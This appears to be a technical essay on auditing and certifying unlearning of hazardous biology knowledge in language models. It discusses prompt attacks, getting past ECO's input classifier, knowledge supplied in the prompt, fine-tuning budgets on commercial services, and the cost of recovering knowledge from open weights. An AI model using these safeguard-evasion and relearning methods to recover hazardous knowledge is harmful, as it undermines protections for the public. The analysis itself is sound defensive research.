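A low open-ended score can also be misleading. NPO, which trains a model to make hazardous answers less likely, scored 28% on multiple choice and only 2% on open-ended questions. That appears much better than RMU's result, but much of the apparent forgetting was a loss of the ability to write. In the example Fan and colleagues print, the NPO model repeats a meaningless fragment. Its MMLU score was 46%, compared with 60% for RMU, and it did considerably worse at following instructions and solving math problems.

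Fan and colleagues found the same trade-off when they ran the stronger version of GCG on all twelve methods. NPO and related methods generally resisted it better than RMU did, possibly because they had damaged the model's ability to produce text. ELM had almost no resistance. Methods designed to withstand attacks mostly did better, except for one variant of RMU.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate how much knowledge an attack recovers, as well as how much the model has forgotten. Feng and colleagues found that the stronger GCG attack restored nearly all of the original accuracy when they measured which letter the model rated most likely, but hardly helped when they scored the text of the answers. A certificate for a chat product should therefore use open-ended questions and require a minimum level of general ability. The open-ended questions need a separate threshold because guessing doesn't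 give them a 25% floor. The certificate should also keep the multiple-choice test, since a customer can type in four options and ask which is right.

### What a finite set of prompts can show

Suppose an auditor tries 3,000 attack prompts and none succeeds. If those prompts were a random sample of what attackers will send, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 succeed, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A certificate for 100,000 queries would still have to allow for up to about 100 successes. The sample is never random, however, because attackers start from prompts that have already worked.

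An auditor who tested the ELM model with the poems and the conversations but not the Hindi filler could have cleared it, even though prompts could still extract most of its biology knowledge. TRU did well under jailbreaks and translation, but those results cover only four attacks. Anyone who finds a prompt that works can post it online, so limiting each customer's queries does little to limit the total. The provider can block the prompt once it learns about it, but it can't take back answers the model has already given.

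Some effective prompts may also remain undiscovered. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, argue that unlearning works like a backdoor, a hidden response that particular words set off. The training ties words from the hazardous papers to scrambled activations and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. When they replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the biology papers, accuracy fell by 19% with RMU and by an average of 43% across six methods that, like NPO, train on preferences between answers.

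Jang and colleagues took the technical terms out of their questions and RMU still resisted them, so the trigger for its scrambling must be broader than a list of words that a prompt could avoid. The experiment is better evidence of how suppression harms legitimate customers, who may get a wrong answer to a harmless question because it mentions a virus.

A developer can make a decent case from prompt tests by varying them widely, adding new ones regularly and fine-tuning the model to get early warning of weaknesses the prompts haven't yet exposed. But it cannot honestly certify that the model resists every prompt. A defensible certificate would cover only the kinds of attack tested, and would expire unless the developer kept testing.

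### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Even perfect removal leaves one route open, which is for the user to bring the knowledge along. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use the title word for putting removed knowledge, or knowledge a model never had, back into it through the prompt. Language models can learn a task from a description they have only just read, a capability called in-context learning. If *M* is the original model, *M*′ the unlearned one and *q* a question about the removed knowledge, ununlearning succeeds when

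*M*′(context + *q*) ≈ *M*(*q*).

Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer then removes "tiger" completely. A user can restore it by defining a tiger in one sentence, because the model still has every concept in the definition, which it needs for cats and zebras. Similarly, a model that knows chemistry well may be able to work out how to make an explosive from a description of its properties, even if it has never seen the word "bomb". Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning is not enough to control content, and that providers will also need filters.

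O'Brien and colleagues measured a simple version of this using 1,000 abstracts from biology papers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each abstract. The questions had to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial for anyone who had it. Models trained on filtered data, which had never learned the subject, performed well when the abstract was in the prompt.

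For some attackers this makes little difference. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model. Their questions support that view because they are designed so that a non-expert with the abstract doesn't need help. The more worrying case, closer to the chemistry example, is a user who supplies something they don't fully understand and has the model do the reasoning. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate that possibility but don't measure how often it works.

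In the same experiment, O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, the suppression method that Che and colleagues tested under the name representation rerouting. It trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones. Surprisingly, models with circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt, because the method interferes with their ability to read about biology as well as to recall it. Fine-tuning combined with the abstract defeated every defence, but a customer who can only send prompts can't fine-tune the model. So for the lenient requirement, suppression can protect better against supplied knowledge than never having had the knowledge. Using circuit breaking on a model that never had the knowledge also gave more resistance to prompts that include worked examples.

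A certificate has to say whether supplied knowledge counts as recovery. If it does, almost any capable model will fail, since a user could paste in the answer and ask for it back. One solution is to run the same family of attacks on a clean baseline *M*₀ and certify that the difference

max Score_K(*M*, *p*) − max Score_K(*M*₀, *p*)

stays small, where each maximum covers all prompts *p* in the attack family. A pasted abstract helps both models equally and cancels out. So does an attack string that contains the answers, provided the auditor searches for a separate string for each model with the same sources of information. What remains is the knowledge that unlearning left behind. The difficulty, as with every use of a clean baseline, is that few developers have one.

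### Certifying the model or the service

That difference is a property of the model, but a regulator may care more about what customers can do with the whole product. If a chatbot with a search tool helps a novice understand a dangerous paper, it doesn't matter much whether the information came from the weights or the web. A closed API therefore needs two certificates. A model certificate would cover the weights, with every filter and tool switched off. A service certificate would cover everything between the customer and the weights, including filters, search tools, monitoring and bans.

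In the research, "robust to prompting" usually describes the model. Li and colleagues, Jang and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues all attacked unlearned models directly. But the case for the lenient requirement relies on filtering, monitoring and patching, which are part of the service. A developer that cites tests of the model as evidence that the service is safe has left out the protections that need testing. Citing tests of the service as evidence about the model is riskier, because a service can look safe while its model still contains all the knowledge that was supposed to be removed.

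ECO, the method of Liu and colleagues, is such a case. A small language model acts as a classifier, estimating the probability that a prompt concerns the forbidden subject. If the estimate is above a threshold, the program corrupts the prompt before the main model reads it, by altering one number in the list that represents each token. It sets the amount of corruption so that the replies score about as well as those of a model without the knowledge, which on multiple-choice questions can mean guessing. The main model's weights don't change, so ECO is practical for models with 236 billion weights and quick to deploy when a new risk appears. If the classifier never made a mistake, ECO could earn a service certificate, but the main model could never earn its own. Thaker and colleagues, however, got past the classifier by asking about two authors in one prompt.

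O'Brien and colleagues judge that input classifiers can greatly reduce the success of prompt attacks but are unlikely to stop all of them. Shumailov and colleagues add that a filter may miss a harmful request split into harmless pieces, and that an attacker can learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

An unlearned model behind a filter is safer than either alone, though perhaps by less than their separate failure rates suggest. Suppose 1% of attack prompts get past the filter and 5% would get an answer from the bare model. If the two failures were unrelated, only 0.05% of prompts would succeed. But a prompt in an unusual language might get past both, and in the worst case every prompt that passes the filter would also work on the model, so 1% would succeed. An auditor can measure this overlap only by testing the two together as well as separately.

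The two certificates also lapse at different times:

| Change | Model certificate | Service certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces its input filter | Still valid | Needs new tests |
| The provider adds web search | Still valid for knowledge in the weights | Needs new tests |
| The provider updates the weights | Needs new tests | Needs new tests |
| Trusted customers get a database of hazardous biology | Still valid | Needs a separate certificate for those customers |
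| Somebody steals the weights | Valid only against prompts | No longer applies |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train its model on filtered data and let only trusted users, such as virologists, look up the missing biology in a database. The provider would then have to show that an anonymous customer's prompts can't reach the database. That is ordinary access control, which is much easier to check than whether knowledge has been removed from a model.

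## What must be shown when customers can fine-tune the model?

When customers fine-tune a model, they change its weights, so they prompt a version the provider never tested. Under the three-part argument this is manageable, because the developer has to show only that customers still can't get the flu answer after as much training as the provider sells. The argument works if some removal method can withstand that much training and the provider can enforce the limit.

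### How a fine-tuning service works

The customer uploads a file of examples, usually prompts paired with the desired replies, and picks a model. The provider runs the training on its own computers and gives the customer an endpoint for the tuned model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes three settings that customers can change. Epochs are complete passes over the file, the learning rate multiplier scales how far each training step moves the weights, and the adapter size controls how many numbers the training can adjust.

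An adapter is a small set of weights that the provider adds to the model without changing the original weights. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an adapter of size *r* for a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns has *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers to train. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while its adapter of size 16 has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Google Cloud offers sizes from 1 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1 to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

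A small adapter limits how much new material the model can absorb, but it may limit relearning much less because the model has learned that material before. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, so a small adapter might be enough to undo it. Because this is a guess, an auditor should test every adapter size the provider sells.

### One provider's limits as a token budget

Google Cloud limits the training file for fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1 GB. This restricts customers far more than the other two limits, which are 10 million text examples and 131,072 tokens per example. Those two alone would allow 1.3 trillion tokens, more than twice what O'Brien and colleagues used to train their models from scratch.

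| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the file | 1 GB of plain English, one byte per character | 1 billion |
| Tokens in the file | 1 billion ÷ 4 characters per token | 250 million |
| One job, one epoch | 250 million × 1 | 250 million |
| One job, three epochs | 250 million × 3 | 750 million |
| One job, ten epochs | 250 million × 10 | 2.5 billion |

The figure of four characters per token comes from Google Cloud's price list, where training tokens are likewise the tokens in the file multiplied by the number of epochs. The result is slightly too high, because formatting takes up part of the file. A file could hold only about 1,900 maximum-length examples. With 10 million examples, each would have 100 characters, and much of that would be formatting.

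The published limits don't cap the number of epochs. By default, the service sets the number based on file size, but the customer can change it. A certificate for "one job" therefore doesn't specify how much training it covers, even though each file has a maximum size.

Price isn't much of a barrier to attackers either. The clearest tuning price on Google's list is for an old model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, at $0.008 per 1,000 training tokens. At that rate, one pass over a full file costs $2,000 and three passes cost $6,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro cost ten times as much. Such prices might deter a lone attacker who needed the whole file, but not an organisation.

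### Repeated jobs and several accounts

A customer who has used up one job can buy another and start from where the last one stopped. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* explains how to add more epochs or examples to a model that a customer has already tuned. If job *i* has a file of *Dᵢ* tokens and runs for *Eᵢ* epochs, the total training behind the final model is

*B* = *D*₁*E*₁ + *D*₂*E*₂ + … + *Dₙ**Eₙ*.

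Google limits how many jobs a project can run at once (the default is at least one), but this quota doesn't limit *n*. If a job with one pass over a full file takes a day, a year of consecutive jobs would train the model on about 91 billion tokens, a sixth of what O'Brien and colleagues used for a whole model. That would cost $730,000 at the old Gemini 1.5 Flash price.

Ordinary customers also chain fine-tuning jobs. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* advises customers to run supervised fine-tuning first, then continue from the result with preference tuning, which teaches a model which of two replies people prefer. Each stage has its own 1 GB limit, so a customer who follows this advice can upload two full files, totaling roughly 500 million tokens before any repetition.

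Each extra account gives an attacker another attempt, with different data or settings, and one success is enough to make the certificate false. It doesn't let the attacker train any one model further, because each account trains its own copy and no customer holds the weights needed to merge the copies. Saved checkpoints also add attempts. Google can keep a version of the model from each epoch, and customers can prompt any of them. A model might recover the flu answer halfway through a job and lose it by the end, so a certificate has to hold at every checkpoint.

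A provider that wants a real limit should count all the training since the certified version, across every job in the chain, and refuse any job that would exceed a fixed total. This should be easy, because the provider runs every job and knows which model it started from. Stopping one person from opening many accounts is harder and requires identity checks.

Counting uploaded tokens also works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and trains on the scores they receive. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* say that Google added reinforcement learning to its console as a preview on September 15, 2026. The customer supplies prompts and a reward function, which can be Python code or another model. The amount of training depends on how many replies the model writes, but a limit on the file covers only the prompts. Google Cloud also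 lets customers run one reinforcement learning job after another, so the budget would have to count generated tokens or training steps as well.

### How little training brings the knowledge back

Li and colleagues tested relearning in an appendix to the WMDP paper. They used Mistral 7B rather than Zephyr-7B, which was built from it, because Zephyr's training for conversation made it hard to fine-tune on plain text. After unlearning hazardous knowledge from Mistral 7B, they trained it on computing text until the loss stopped changing, and its performance on the WMDP cybersecurity questions returned.

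It is unclear which computing text they used. Their description of the experiment names the retain corpus, which they collected with search terms such as "databases", "operating systems" and "web development", but the caption of their graph names the forget set, which is about offensive hacking. If they used the retain corpus, harmless text was enough to bring the knowledge back, and a provider screening the file would have found nothing wrong with it. If they used the forget set, the model was trained on the subject that had been removed, and may have learned some of it again from that text.

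Two other papers from 2024 make the harmless explanation at least plausible. Łucki and colleagues, whose attack strings also defeated RMU, fine-tuned an RMU-treated model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of its hazardous capabilities. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used small training sets only loosely related to the removed knowledge. After training on public medical articles, an unlearned model could again produce harmful information about bioweapons. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, as Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts also indicates. The training only had to stop the unlearning from hiding it.

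Later unlearning methods resist fine-tuning better, but not well enough for a model that customers can fine-tune. In 2025, Che and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning reversed much of the unlearning from every useful method they tested. Yan and colleagues' method, PRISM, failed within 100 steps. The strongest result comes from data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats.

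These results look very different when compared with the 250 million tokens in a full Gemini file. The first two rows of the table use an assumed 500 tokens per example.

| Result | Training used | Share of one full file |
|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues: most of the knowledge returned after RMU | 10 unrelated examples | 0.002% |
| Che and colleagues: at least 30 points returned after each useful method | up to 128 examples | 0.03% |
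| O'Brien and colleagues: filtered models still resisted | 300 million tokens | 120% |

At the old Gemini 1.5 Flash price, one pass over 128 such examples would cost about 50 cents. A smaller file limit wouldn't solve the problem either. Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for good results, so any commercially useful limit would be far above ten examples, and a limit low enough to rule out the attacks by Che and colleagues would also rule out most of the customers the service is for.

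These experiments used small open models, and some of the attacks trained all the weights, so the results don't show how Gemini would behave with an adapter. Google also hasn't said that it relies on unlearning. Still, the gap is a factor of thousands. A developer that wants to certify an unlearned model for a service of this size needs new evidence and should expect the methods tested so far to fail.

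Filtering is much more promising, though two passes over one full file already exceed the training that O'Brien and colleagues tested. No removal method can prevent relearning entirely, because a customer with enough data can teach the subject even to a model that never knew it. If a clean baseline reaches the threshold *T* after 400 million tokens, a certificate for 500 million tokens is false for any model that learns at least as quickly. The developer can lower the token budget or certify the weaker claim that the model relearns no faster than the clean baseline.

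### Screening the training data

A provider can also screen a customer's file before training on it, which nobody can do for open weights. Screening should catch a customer who uploads papers on enhancing pathogens. It is less useful when a model can relearn the removed knowledge from unrelated text, since a screener could correctly judge every example to be unrelated and approve the whole file.

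*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies et al., 2025) concludes that checking training samples one at a time has proven limits. Screening therefore belongs in a service certificate, along with input filters and bans. For the model certificate, the auditor should assume that the customer's data gets through screening. Otherwise the certificate would depend on the screener, and the provider would have to renew it after every change to the screening rules.

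### Unlearning after the customer trains

So far the provider has unlearned the model before letting the customer train it. Unlearning after the customer's training avoids much of the problem. The WMDP paper was mainly about this second order, and Li and colleagues write in its appendix that their work focuses on providers that apply unlearning just before serving the model. Their relearning experiment instead trained the model after unlearning, to test what would happen with open weights. It counts against unlearning before the customer trains, but doesn't directly contradict their main proposal.

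Let *M* be the original model, *U* the unlearning procedure and *F_D* the customer's training on dataset *D*. If the provider unlearns first, the certificate has to establish that

max Score_K(*F_D*(*U*(*M*)), *p*) < *T*,

where the maximum covers every dataset *D* within the budget and every prompt *p*. If the provider unlearns last, the claim becomes

max Score_K(*U*(*F_D*(*M*)), *p*) < *T*.

If unlearning comes after the customer's fine-tuning, the customer can only prompt the finished model, so the unlearning doesn't have to withstand further training. A method such as RMU, which resists many prompts but fails after fine-tuning, might then be good enough. Unlearning at this stage can also remove hazardous knowledge that the customer has added, which unlearning before fine-tuning can't do.

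But the formula still includes *D*, which the customer chooses before the unlearning runs. The customer could choose data that leaves the model in a state the procedure handles badly, or that teaches it hazardous facts the provider's collection of papers doesn't cover. The proposal is sensible, but Li and colleagues' experiments begin with models as their developers released them, so their good results for RMU are no evidence that the proposal works on a model that a hostile customer has just trained.

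The provider has to apply unlearning to every checkpoint before the customer can prompt it. If the customer then continues training from the unlearned version, the provider has to apply unlearning again to the result.

An auditor can't inspect every customer's model, but could certify the provider's unlearning procedure. The auditor would open an account, train the worst versions it could within the budget, let the provider unlearn them and then attack the results with prompts. This is a better test than sampling ordinary customers' models, nearly all of which come from people with no interest in viruses.

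#### The cost of unlearning every version

Unlearning takes fairly little compute. In the first version of their method, Li and colleagues tried between 10 and 1,000 weight updates, all within three layers. Finding good settings took more work. The weight *α*, which protects the model's ordinary abilities, was 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and only 7 for Yi-34B. They considered five values of *α* and five training lengths, or 25 combinations for each candidate layer. Versions of a single model are probably similar enough to share settings, but a provider would have to check this, especially for customers who had fine-tuned heavily.

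Serving the unlearned models could cost more than producing them. With adapters, a provider can keep one copy of a large model and add each customer's small set of weights when a request arrives. If it unlearns by changing the large model separately for each customer, it must store a full copy per customer, each taking 68 GB for a 34-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight. Google Cloud warns that full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, also makes a model more expensive to serve as well as to train. The provider could try to confine the unlearning to the adapter, but it would need to test whether the result was equally robust.

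#### The effect on the customer's work

A more serious complaint from honest customers is that unlearning may remove what they paid to add. When Li and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Yi-34B, its score fell from 84% to 46% on MMLU's computer security questions and from 67% to 52% on college computer science. A security company that fine-tuned a model on its own incident reports could get back a worse model than the one it started with.

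Li and colleagues also unlearned whole school subjects from Zephyr-7B, which gives an idea of how far the damage spreads.

| Subject unlearned | Score on that subject | Related subject to keep | Score on the related subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 |

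Mathematics scores barely fell, while jurisprudence lost even more points than law, the subject being removed. So removing hazardous virology probably poses little risk to a hospital that trains a model to write discharge notes, but a large risk to a vaccine laboratory.

The provider could try to protect the customer's work by adding the customer's file to the ordinary text on which RMU is meant to preserve the model's behavior. Protection is most needed when the file is close to the hazardous subject, but this method is least likely to help then because such text tends to undo the unlearning. Adding a hostile customer's file would also train the model to keep the knowledge the provider wanted to remove.

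It makes more sense to verify a vaccine laboratory and give it a model that still has the knowledge, as Li and colleagues recommend. A similar arrangement already exists for prompting. According to Google Cloud, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets verified organisations use some Claude models for defensive security work without the default restrictions on dual-use requests. Extending this to fine-tuning would require a separate certificate or, more likely, no certificate, since the customer would intentionally be given the knowledge.

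For everyone else, a provider could test each tuned model and unlearn only those that fail. Google Cloud already offers automatic quality evaluations for some models when a tuning job ends. A provider could test for hazardous knowledge at the same point and withhold the endpoint if the score exceeded *T*. Most customers would keep their models as trained. However, a finite set of prompts could miss hazardous knowledge in a model that an attacker had trained, possibly with that test in mind. Unlearning by default and exempting customers whose work clearly suffers would be safer but harder to sell.

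### From no new training to early checkpoints

Treating fine-tuning services as a single access level is becoming less useful, because providers are moving in opposite directions. OpenAI is closing its self-serve service in stages. In a later stage, on July 2, 2026, it cut off training for organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It gives no safety reason for the closure.

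From January 6, 2027, customers will not be able to start new self-serve training, but they will still be prompting the models they have already tuned. This makes an auditor's job easier because the set of tuned models will be fixed, nobody will be able to train them further, and OpenAI could in principle test each one or apply unlearning to it. A certificate that covers only the original model would still leave out all the tuned ones.

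Google still sells adapter training and is adding new kinds. Amazon sells much deeper access through its Nova Forge service. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* describes "open training" models, which let organisations start from early checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models and mix their own data with data Amazon has selected. Customers can also use reinforcement learning with reward functions that run on their own systems.

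AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* describes a model that has only finished pre-training, the long first stage of learning from general text, as "at its peak for learning new domains". AWS therefore recommends this starting point to customers with large amounts of unlabelled text. Customers with less can start at an intermediate stage called mid-training. AWS also offers a choice between adapters and full fine-tuning, and lets customers write their own training procedure. Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug developer, reports that its version of Nova 2 Lite beat existing language models by 20% to 50% at predicting the properties of molecules, which suggests that customers can teach a model technical knowledge as well as adjust its tone.

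| | OpenAI self-serve, from January 6, 2027 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Amazon Nova Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No new training | Finished model, or the customer's tuned version | Checkpoints from pre-training onward |
| What training changes | Nothing further | An adapter of size 1 to 16 | An adapter or all the weights |
| Data | None | Up to 1 GB per supervised job | The customer's data, optionally mixed with Amazon's |
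| What a certificate must cover | Tuned models that already exist | Every chain of jobs within a stated total | Every checkpoint on offer, and all later training |

Early checkpoints cause a problem that a smaller token budget can't fix. Developers normally unlearn a finished model. If Amazon did that with Nova, a customer who started from the pre-training checkpoint would get a model that still had all the hazardous knowledge, and wouldn't need any training to recover it. A certificate for the finished model wouldn't cover that customer's model. Amazon could unlearn each checkpoint separately, but the customer would then put it through the kind of long training that is most likely to undo unlearning. Amazon could also unlearn the customer's final model, but that would damage some of the customer's work. Data filtering has a clear advantage here because no checkpoint can learn from hazardous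 papers that were never in the training data.

Nova Forge includes tools for aligning a model during training and moderating its replies afterward. These tools can support a service certificate, but they don't remove knowledge. An auditor would also need to find out where the trained weights go. AWS tells customers that their custom models stay in their own AWS accounts. If a customer can use a model there but can't copy its weights, Amazon can still limit further training and shut the model down. If the customer can copy the weights, Amazon can't enforce a training budget, and the certificate has to meet the requirement for open weights.

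## What can robustness to arbitrary modification mean for open weights?

If "arbitrary modification" is taken literally, every open-weight model fails the requirement, even one trained without any virology papers, because anyone who downloads a model can change every weight in it. O'Brien and colleagues published filtered and unfiltered versions of their research model with the same architecture (the number and arrangement of the weights). An attacker can turn the filtered model into the unfiltered one by copying the unfiltered model's file over it.

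More formally, let *W* be the set of all weights that fit a given architecture. An attacker with an unlimited budget can get from any member of *W* to any other, so the certificate would have to claim that

max Score_K(*w*) < *T*,

where the maximum covers every *w* in *W*. The released model doesn't appear in this claim at all. If any weights in *W* encode the flu answer, the claim is false for every model with that architecture, including a clean baseline.

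Banning copying wouldn't make the requirement achievable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". A workable requirement therefore has to specify how much work recovery takes, or how much danger the recovered model adds.

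### Three workable requirements

Let the recovery cost *C*(*M*) of a model *M* be the cost of the cheapest attack that raises *M*'s score on knowledge *K* to the threshold *T*. A fixed-cost requirement sets a minimum for *C*(*M*) in advance, such as a million dollars. A clean-baseline requirement sets the minimum at the cost of teaching *K* to a clean baseline. A marginal-risk requirement limits how much the recovered model can add to what people can already download, on the assumption that somebody will recover everything.

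A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose it costs $500 to teach a clean baseline the subject and $600 to recover it from the released model. The released model meets the clean-baseline requirement, but the recovery cost is far below a million dollars. It meets the marginal-risk requirement only if some public model is already about as dangerous.

Locksmiths have long used something like the fixed-cost requirement. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point to the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful even though the safe can still be opened, because a guard may arrive within that time. Someone attacking a downloaded model can work undisturbed for months, so the limit for open weights has to be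 money, data or skill rather than time.

### What an attacker has to pay for

The computing needed for a fine-tuning attack is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues ran their longest attacks in about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 per chip per hour. They concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

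Good training text may cost much more. The attacks used 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, whose creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions. O'Brien and colleagues use that figure to estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble a good collection. Dangerous documents could be harder to find than these fairly harmless substitutes. The estimate is rough, since the $200,000 also paid for the questions, and nobody has measured how the effort put into a dataset affects the damage it can do. Researchers can apply for the WMDP biology documents instead of paying to recreate them.

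The recovered model is just as easy to share, which is a bigger problem for a fixed-cost requirement. Once one attacker pays *C*(*M*) and posts the result, everyone else gets it for free, so the required cost has to deter the best-funded plausible attacker as well as the typical user. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own open models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a budget of at least a million dollars for computing alone. A certificate that guarantees a recovery cost of only $10,000 would offer almost no protection against an attacker with that budget.

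A high recovery cost also protects people only if attackers have no cheaper option. If an equally capable public model already gives the flu answer, making another model expensive to attack does very little for public safety.

### Recovery cost after data filtering

The best evidence that knowledge can be made hard to recover comes from data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract key terms from the WMDP documents for their list of suspicious biology terms. For the gentler version of the filter, they trained a small classifier on 198,184 documents, including some labelled by experts. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. They replaced the discarded text so that every model trained on the same amount.

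The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it reached 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions. To prevent models from guessing by comparing options, they also ran a version that leaves the options out of the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version. On the stricter multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored better than chance, and circuit breaking, the suppression method, lowered scores more than filtering did.

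The attacks reversed that order. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the WMDP documents for two passes (305 million tokens in all, or about 10,000 steps). Two of the four runs trained all the weights and the other two trained adapters. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the suppression methods did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores at all, as one would expect if they lack the knowledge.

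An attack that directly alters the model's activations while it processes a question did surprisingly well against filtering. It raised scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the version without options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the attack trained the models to use tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Combining filtering with circuit breaking strengthened the defence against this attack.

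This supports a claim about 305 million tokens of a particular text, under the attacks tested. It doesn't establish a cost in dollars, and later experiments with rescaled weights challenge the claim. It also provides little evidence about toxic language or willingness to obey harmful requests, which filtering hasn't reliably prevented, possibly because they don't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents.

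### The ratio of recovery cost to clean-baseline cost

For the clean-baseline requirement, the natural measure is

*R* = *C*(*M*) / *C*(*M*₀),

where *M*₀ is the clean baseline and both costs use the same attacks, threshold and units. If *R* is well below 1, the attacker has a head start, which suggests that some of the knowledge is still in the weights. If *R* is 1, recovery is as hard as teaching the subject from scratch. Above 1, the model is harder to teach than one that never knew the subject.

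The idea predates concerns about open weights. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes the Anamnesis Index, which compares how many epochs the unlearned and retrained models need to come within a set margin of the original model's accuracy. Its values have the same interpretation as those of *R*. For language models, tokens are a better unit than epochs, because one epoch can contain anywhere from a hundred examples to a million.

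*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides figures for a worked example. It used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to about 1 billion weights. Each attack fine-tuned a model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took for the largest models. The last column gives *R* recalculated with token filtering as the baseline.

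| Method | PubMed tokens needed | *R*, document filtering as baseline | *R*, token filtering as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.16 | 1.00 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.36 | 9.4 |

Document filtering discards whole documents, while token filtering hides only the medical words and passages. The verdict on RMU depends on which one is used as the clean baseline. RMU leaves the model harder for an attacker to reteach than the document-filtered baseline, but apparently easier than the token-filtered one. Both filters are imperfect, so a certificate would have to name the filter as well as the ratio.

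The RMU row is not evidence that unlearning removes knowledge, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had little medical knowledge left to hide after document filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found filtering ten times as robust to fine-tuning attacks as a leading unlearning method. With their filtered model as the clean baseline, *R* for the unlearning method is about 0.1. A regulator who asked only for "the ratio after RMU" could get 1.47 or something far lower, depending on what the model had learned beforehand.

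Rathi and Radford also report a much larger number, but it measures how poorly the model performs at release, before any attack, rather than the effort needed to recover the knowledge. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text so badly that an unfiltered model could match it with 1/7,000 of the training compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. By this measure, token filtering did more than 200 times better than document filtering, but in Glarou and Jaggi's attacks it only about doubled the effort needed to recover the knowledge. The comparison is loose because the models and filters differ, but it is still a good reason not to infer that a model will resist recovery because it performs poorly at release.

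A ratio of two costs can also be high when both costs are small. The document-filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. At the old Gemini 1.5 Flash price, that would cost about 80 cents, and even DETER would raise it only to $17. A certificate for open weights therefore needs a minimum cost as well as a minimum ratio.

#### Why the two filtering results differ so much

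O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many as the document-filtered model in the table. The threshold probably explains much of this difference. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas a WMDP question requires a particular fact. The document-filtered model in the table also had a lower target, because the unfiltered 1-billion-weight model had trained on about 20 billion tokens, while the unfiltered model in the WMDP tests had trained on 550 billion.

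For a certificate, the threshold should be a score on questions about the hazardous subject, because somebody planning an attack needs answers. How well a model predicts text is a convenient substitute for small models, which score close to chance on most exams.

### Making the subject harder to learn

DETER gets its higher ratio by combining filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi first remove the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the tokens, and train on the rest as usual. After every 50 training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Ordinary training then repairs much of the damage this does to other subjects.

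DETER's side effects were modest. At 1 billion weights, it barely changed how well the model predicted ordinary text. It left the model somewhat worse at biology than document filtering did, but better than token filtering did. DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times as many tokens at 113 million weights to 20 times at 1 billion.

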